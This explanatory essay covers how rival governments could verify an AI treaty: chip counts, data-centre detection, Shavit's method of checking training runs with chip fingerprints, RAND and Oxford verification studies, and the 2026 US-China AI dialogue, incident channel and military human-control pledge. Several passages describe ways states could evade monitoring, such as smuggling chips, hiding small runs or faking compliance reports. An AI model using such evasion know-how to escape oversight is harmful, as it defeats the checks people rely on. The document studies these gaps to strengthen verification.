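Missile treaties limited things that governments could count. The 1972 agreement covered launchers but not warheads, because satellites couldn't see inside a missile. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if it limited the number of chips while developers found ways to get more from each one.

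| What a treaty might limit | How a rival could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, counts in data centres | Smuggled chips, and chips a country makes for itself |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | The outside of a building doesn't show what its computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips, checked by repeating part of the run | The records contain the developer's data and methods |
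| Small training runs | Mostly informers and espionage | A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building |
| Algorithms | Mostly informers and espionage | A better training method can be sent in an email |
| Use of a finished model | Logs from large data centres | Anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere |

Large training runs are the most promising target. At the speed used earlier for rented chips, a run of 10^26 operations would use 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a month. With cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, so a rival could probably find the site from its power lines and cooling equipment.

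That advantage will shrink if training keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, about 1,600 chips could do the same job four years later. They would need little more than two megawatts, which would be easy to hide in a factory. The treaty's threshold would then have to be lowered every few years, or the treaty would no longer cover models with today's capabilities.

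Counting chips is already difficult. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, more than the large training run above would need.

China is also making more of its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is many years behind. American officials can't count Chinese-made chips from export records. American chip controls, including the November 2026 rule on rented computing, may therefore slow Chinese developers but also make a later agreement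 harder to check.

### What an inspector might learn

Inspectors could learn where a large AI data centre's power and cooling are vulnerable, even though its location, unlike a hidden missile's, is rarely secret. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Under that kind of deterrence, a government would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its data centres.

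The greater danger is probably copying. Counting a country's missiles doesn't give the inspector's government any missiles, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model. Learning a new training method may be just as valuable. An inspector could also discover how far ahead the other side is, and that kind of knowledge made the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

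In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily distinguish a technology's civilian and military uses and the technology is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, and they see many secrets unrelated to the treaty. Frontier AI seems to fit that description well. The same model may help both a bank and a navy, and the only difference may be the instructions it receives.

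Limiting how developers train all large models, whatever their purpose, would be easier because inspectors wouldn't need to decide whether a training run was military. But governments would also have to accept limits on commercial work.

### How to check a training run

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.

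1. While a model trains, each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record that explains them.
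4. They repeat short pieces of the run. If the results match, the record is probably honest, and they can check whether the run broke any rules.

Random sampling keeps the number of visits manageable. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. This works only if inspectors know about all 100,000 chips and nobody has tampered with the fingerprints.

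The third and fourth steps require access to the developer's most valuable secrets. One solution is for the host to repeat the training in a sealed facility that reports only whether the run complied. The covers on New START's warheads similarly protected secrets during inspections. But inspectors could see for themselves how many objects lay under the covers, whereas a computer's report of "compliant" could be false, and the computer could be leaking data. Both governments would have to trust the computer's chips and software, and each would suspect any machine the other had built.

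### How ready the technology is

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues examine how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Of the six approaches they describe, one relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers.

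Several imperfect methods can work well together. If six independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would go undetected less than 2% of the time. With only the three that rely on people, it would go undetected 12.5% of the time. Real methods are less independent, because a government that can frighten a whistleblower into silence can probably also coach the employees whom inspectors interview.

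Baker and colleagues think states could "eventually" verify compliance. They mainly caution that many of the devices for doing so don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They also warn that the same monitoring could help governments abuse or concentrate power.

Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report. They find that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need a large investment in new monitoring equipment.

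The two studies are mostly compatible, because whether an agreement can be verified depends on what it requires. Two governments could start counting large data centres fairly soon, but they couldn't yet confirm from a distance that a rival had tested a model properly before using it. Both studies also concentrate on large-scale computing, so even fully successful verification would leave small runs and copied models largely uncovered.

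A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, shows what closing those gaps might require. The treaty would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about half a million dollars' worth, and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would have to cover university laboratories and ordinary companies as well as frontier developers. Wider coverage makes cheating harder, but it also exposes more secrets, which makes the treaty harder for states to accept.

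None of these studies reports a trial between rival governments, so estimates of readiness depend mainly on engineering judgement about equipment that no hostile state has tried to fool.

### Requests for an agreement

People in the AI industry began asking for international limits before governments had a way to verify compliance. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 was one such request. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries.

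Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could become useful for an international agreement because they would see things that satellites can't. But Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators chosen by American companies. Chinese developers would need evaluators too, and each government would want some say over the evaluators whose assurances it relied on.

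The second and third steps depend on each other. If American companies slowed down together while Chinese companies didn't, the American companies might lose their lead within months. If the two governments agreed on a slower pace, they would have to decide what to measure. A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to check, but developers could keep improving their algorithms while obeying it. A pledge to slow down without such a limit would be almost impossible to check.

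### What the governments agreed in September

China and the US held the first official AI dialogue under Trump and Xi's trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It took place during the eighth round of those talks. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

Expectations were low. On the second day of the visit, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that he wanted to "leave [AI] exactly where it is" and that China did too. Even so, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

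The Chinese and American written accounts of the deal almost match. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "by November".

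Only the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement over the name is minor, but it could matter later if the channel covers "SI incidents" in one country and "AI incidents" in the other. For example, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an AI agent that steals passwords could say that it isn't superintelligent.

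Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The details were still unsettled when Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

Bessent had hoped for more from the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing methods are a sensible first subject for rivals, because a country can explain how it tests for a dangerous capability without revealing its best model. But a detailed test of whether a model can help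 make weapons could itself be dangerous to share.

### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and demanded that AI always remain under human control, Global Times reported. He had gone further at a Shanghai conference in July, asking for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

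Trump told the APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything that would control or stifle it. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with its bad elements. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, he called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes notes that the account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

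The next day, in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them. In an NBC interview, he said that both leaders thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, but that they hadn't discussed definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

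Trump's statements are less contradictory than they sound. He objects to rules that an international body might impose on American companies. A deal between two presidents wouldn't need such a body and would leave each free to withdraw. Xi risks little by favoring shared global rules while Washington refuses to negotiate them, so his statements aren't strong evidence that China would accept inspectors.

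### Human control of military decisions

Bessent reported the most specific commitment from Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, according to AsiaOne, he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

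His description contains two different rules. One requires human involvement in any military decision, so an AI system couldn't choose a target for even a single drone without a person. The other covers only major actions and would allow that. Nobody has said which rule Xi accepted. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's published remarks are about human control of AI in general.

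In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen agreement extends the same principle to conventional weapons, but the evidence for this is his description in a television interview.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard from outside. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but can't show whether an officer or a program ordered it. Even inside the command centre, an inspector would have to decide how much human involvement counts as control, because an officer who has three seconds to approve each of a machine's recommendations is formally in control but may approve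 every one.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does, and that commanders under pressure may come to depend on machine recommendations. Each side then has a reason to shorten human review if it suspects that the other has done so. But each also has good reason to keep its own commanders in charge, because an AI system that started a war by mistake would endanger the country that built it. The rule might therefore work if each side were assured that the other was following it, but a promise that nobody can check provides little assurance.

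### Which commitments can bind

None of the 2026 commitments is a treaty, and the published texts contain no penalty for breaking them. They differ mainly in what the other side can observe.

Each government can tell whether officials attend the AI dialogue and can test the incident channel by sending messages, but it can't tell what the other government has decided not to report. The channel also doesn't oblige either government to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

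The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about communication in a crisis. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the two presidents later agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. These talks could help the two countries explain an accident before it became a military confrontation, but they don't limit what either may build.

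Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, a trade dispute could also interrupt it. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China has suspended talks on a dangerous technology over an unrelated dispute before, when it halted nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

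The two presidents' next chance to agree on something firmer about AI was the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dated to 14 and 15 December. On 4 December, Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026) reported that Trump expected China to be represented there. The summit had not yet taken place.

A deadline for reporting incidents would be a modest addition, and it wouldn't require laboratory inspections. But Washington can only warn Beijing about accidents it knows about, and developers can be slow to report them, as OpenAI was after the Medicare breach. California's law requires incident reports, but they go to the state. For the channel to work, American companies would need to report promptly to the federal government, and Chinese developers would need to do the same with their government.
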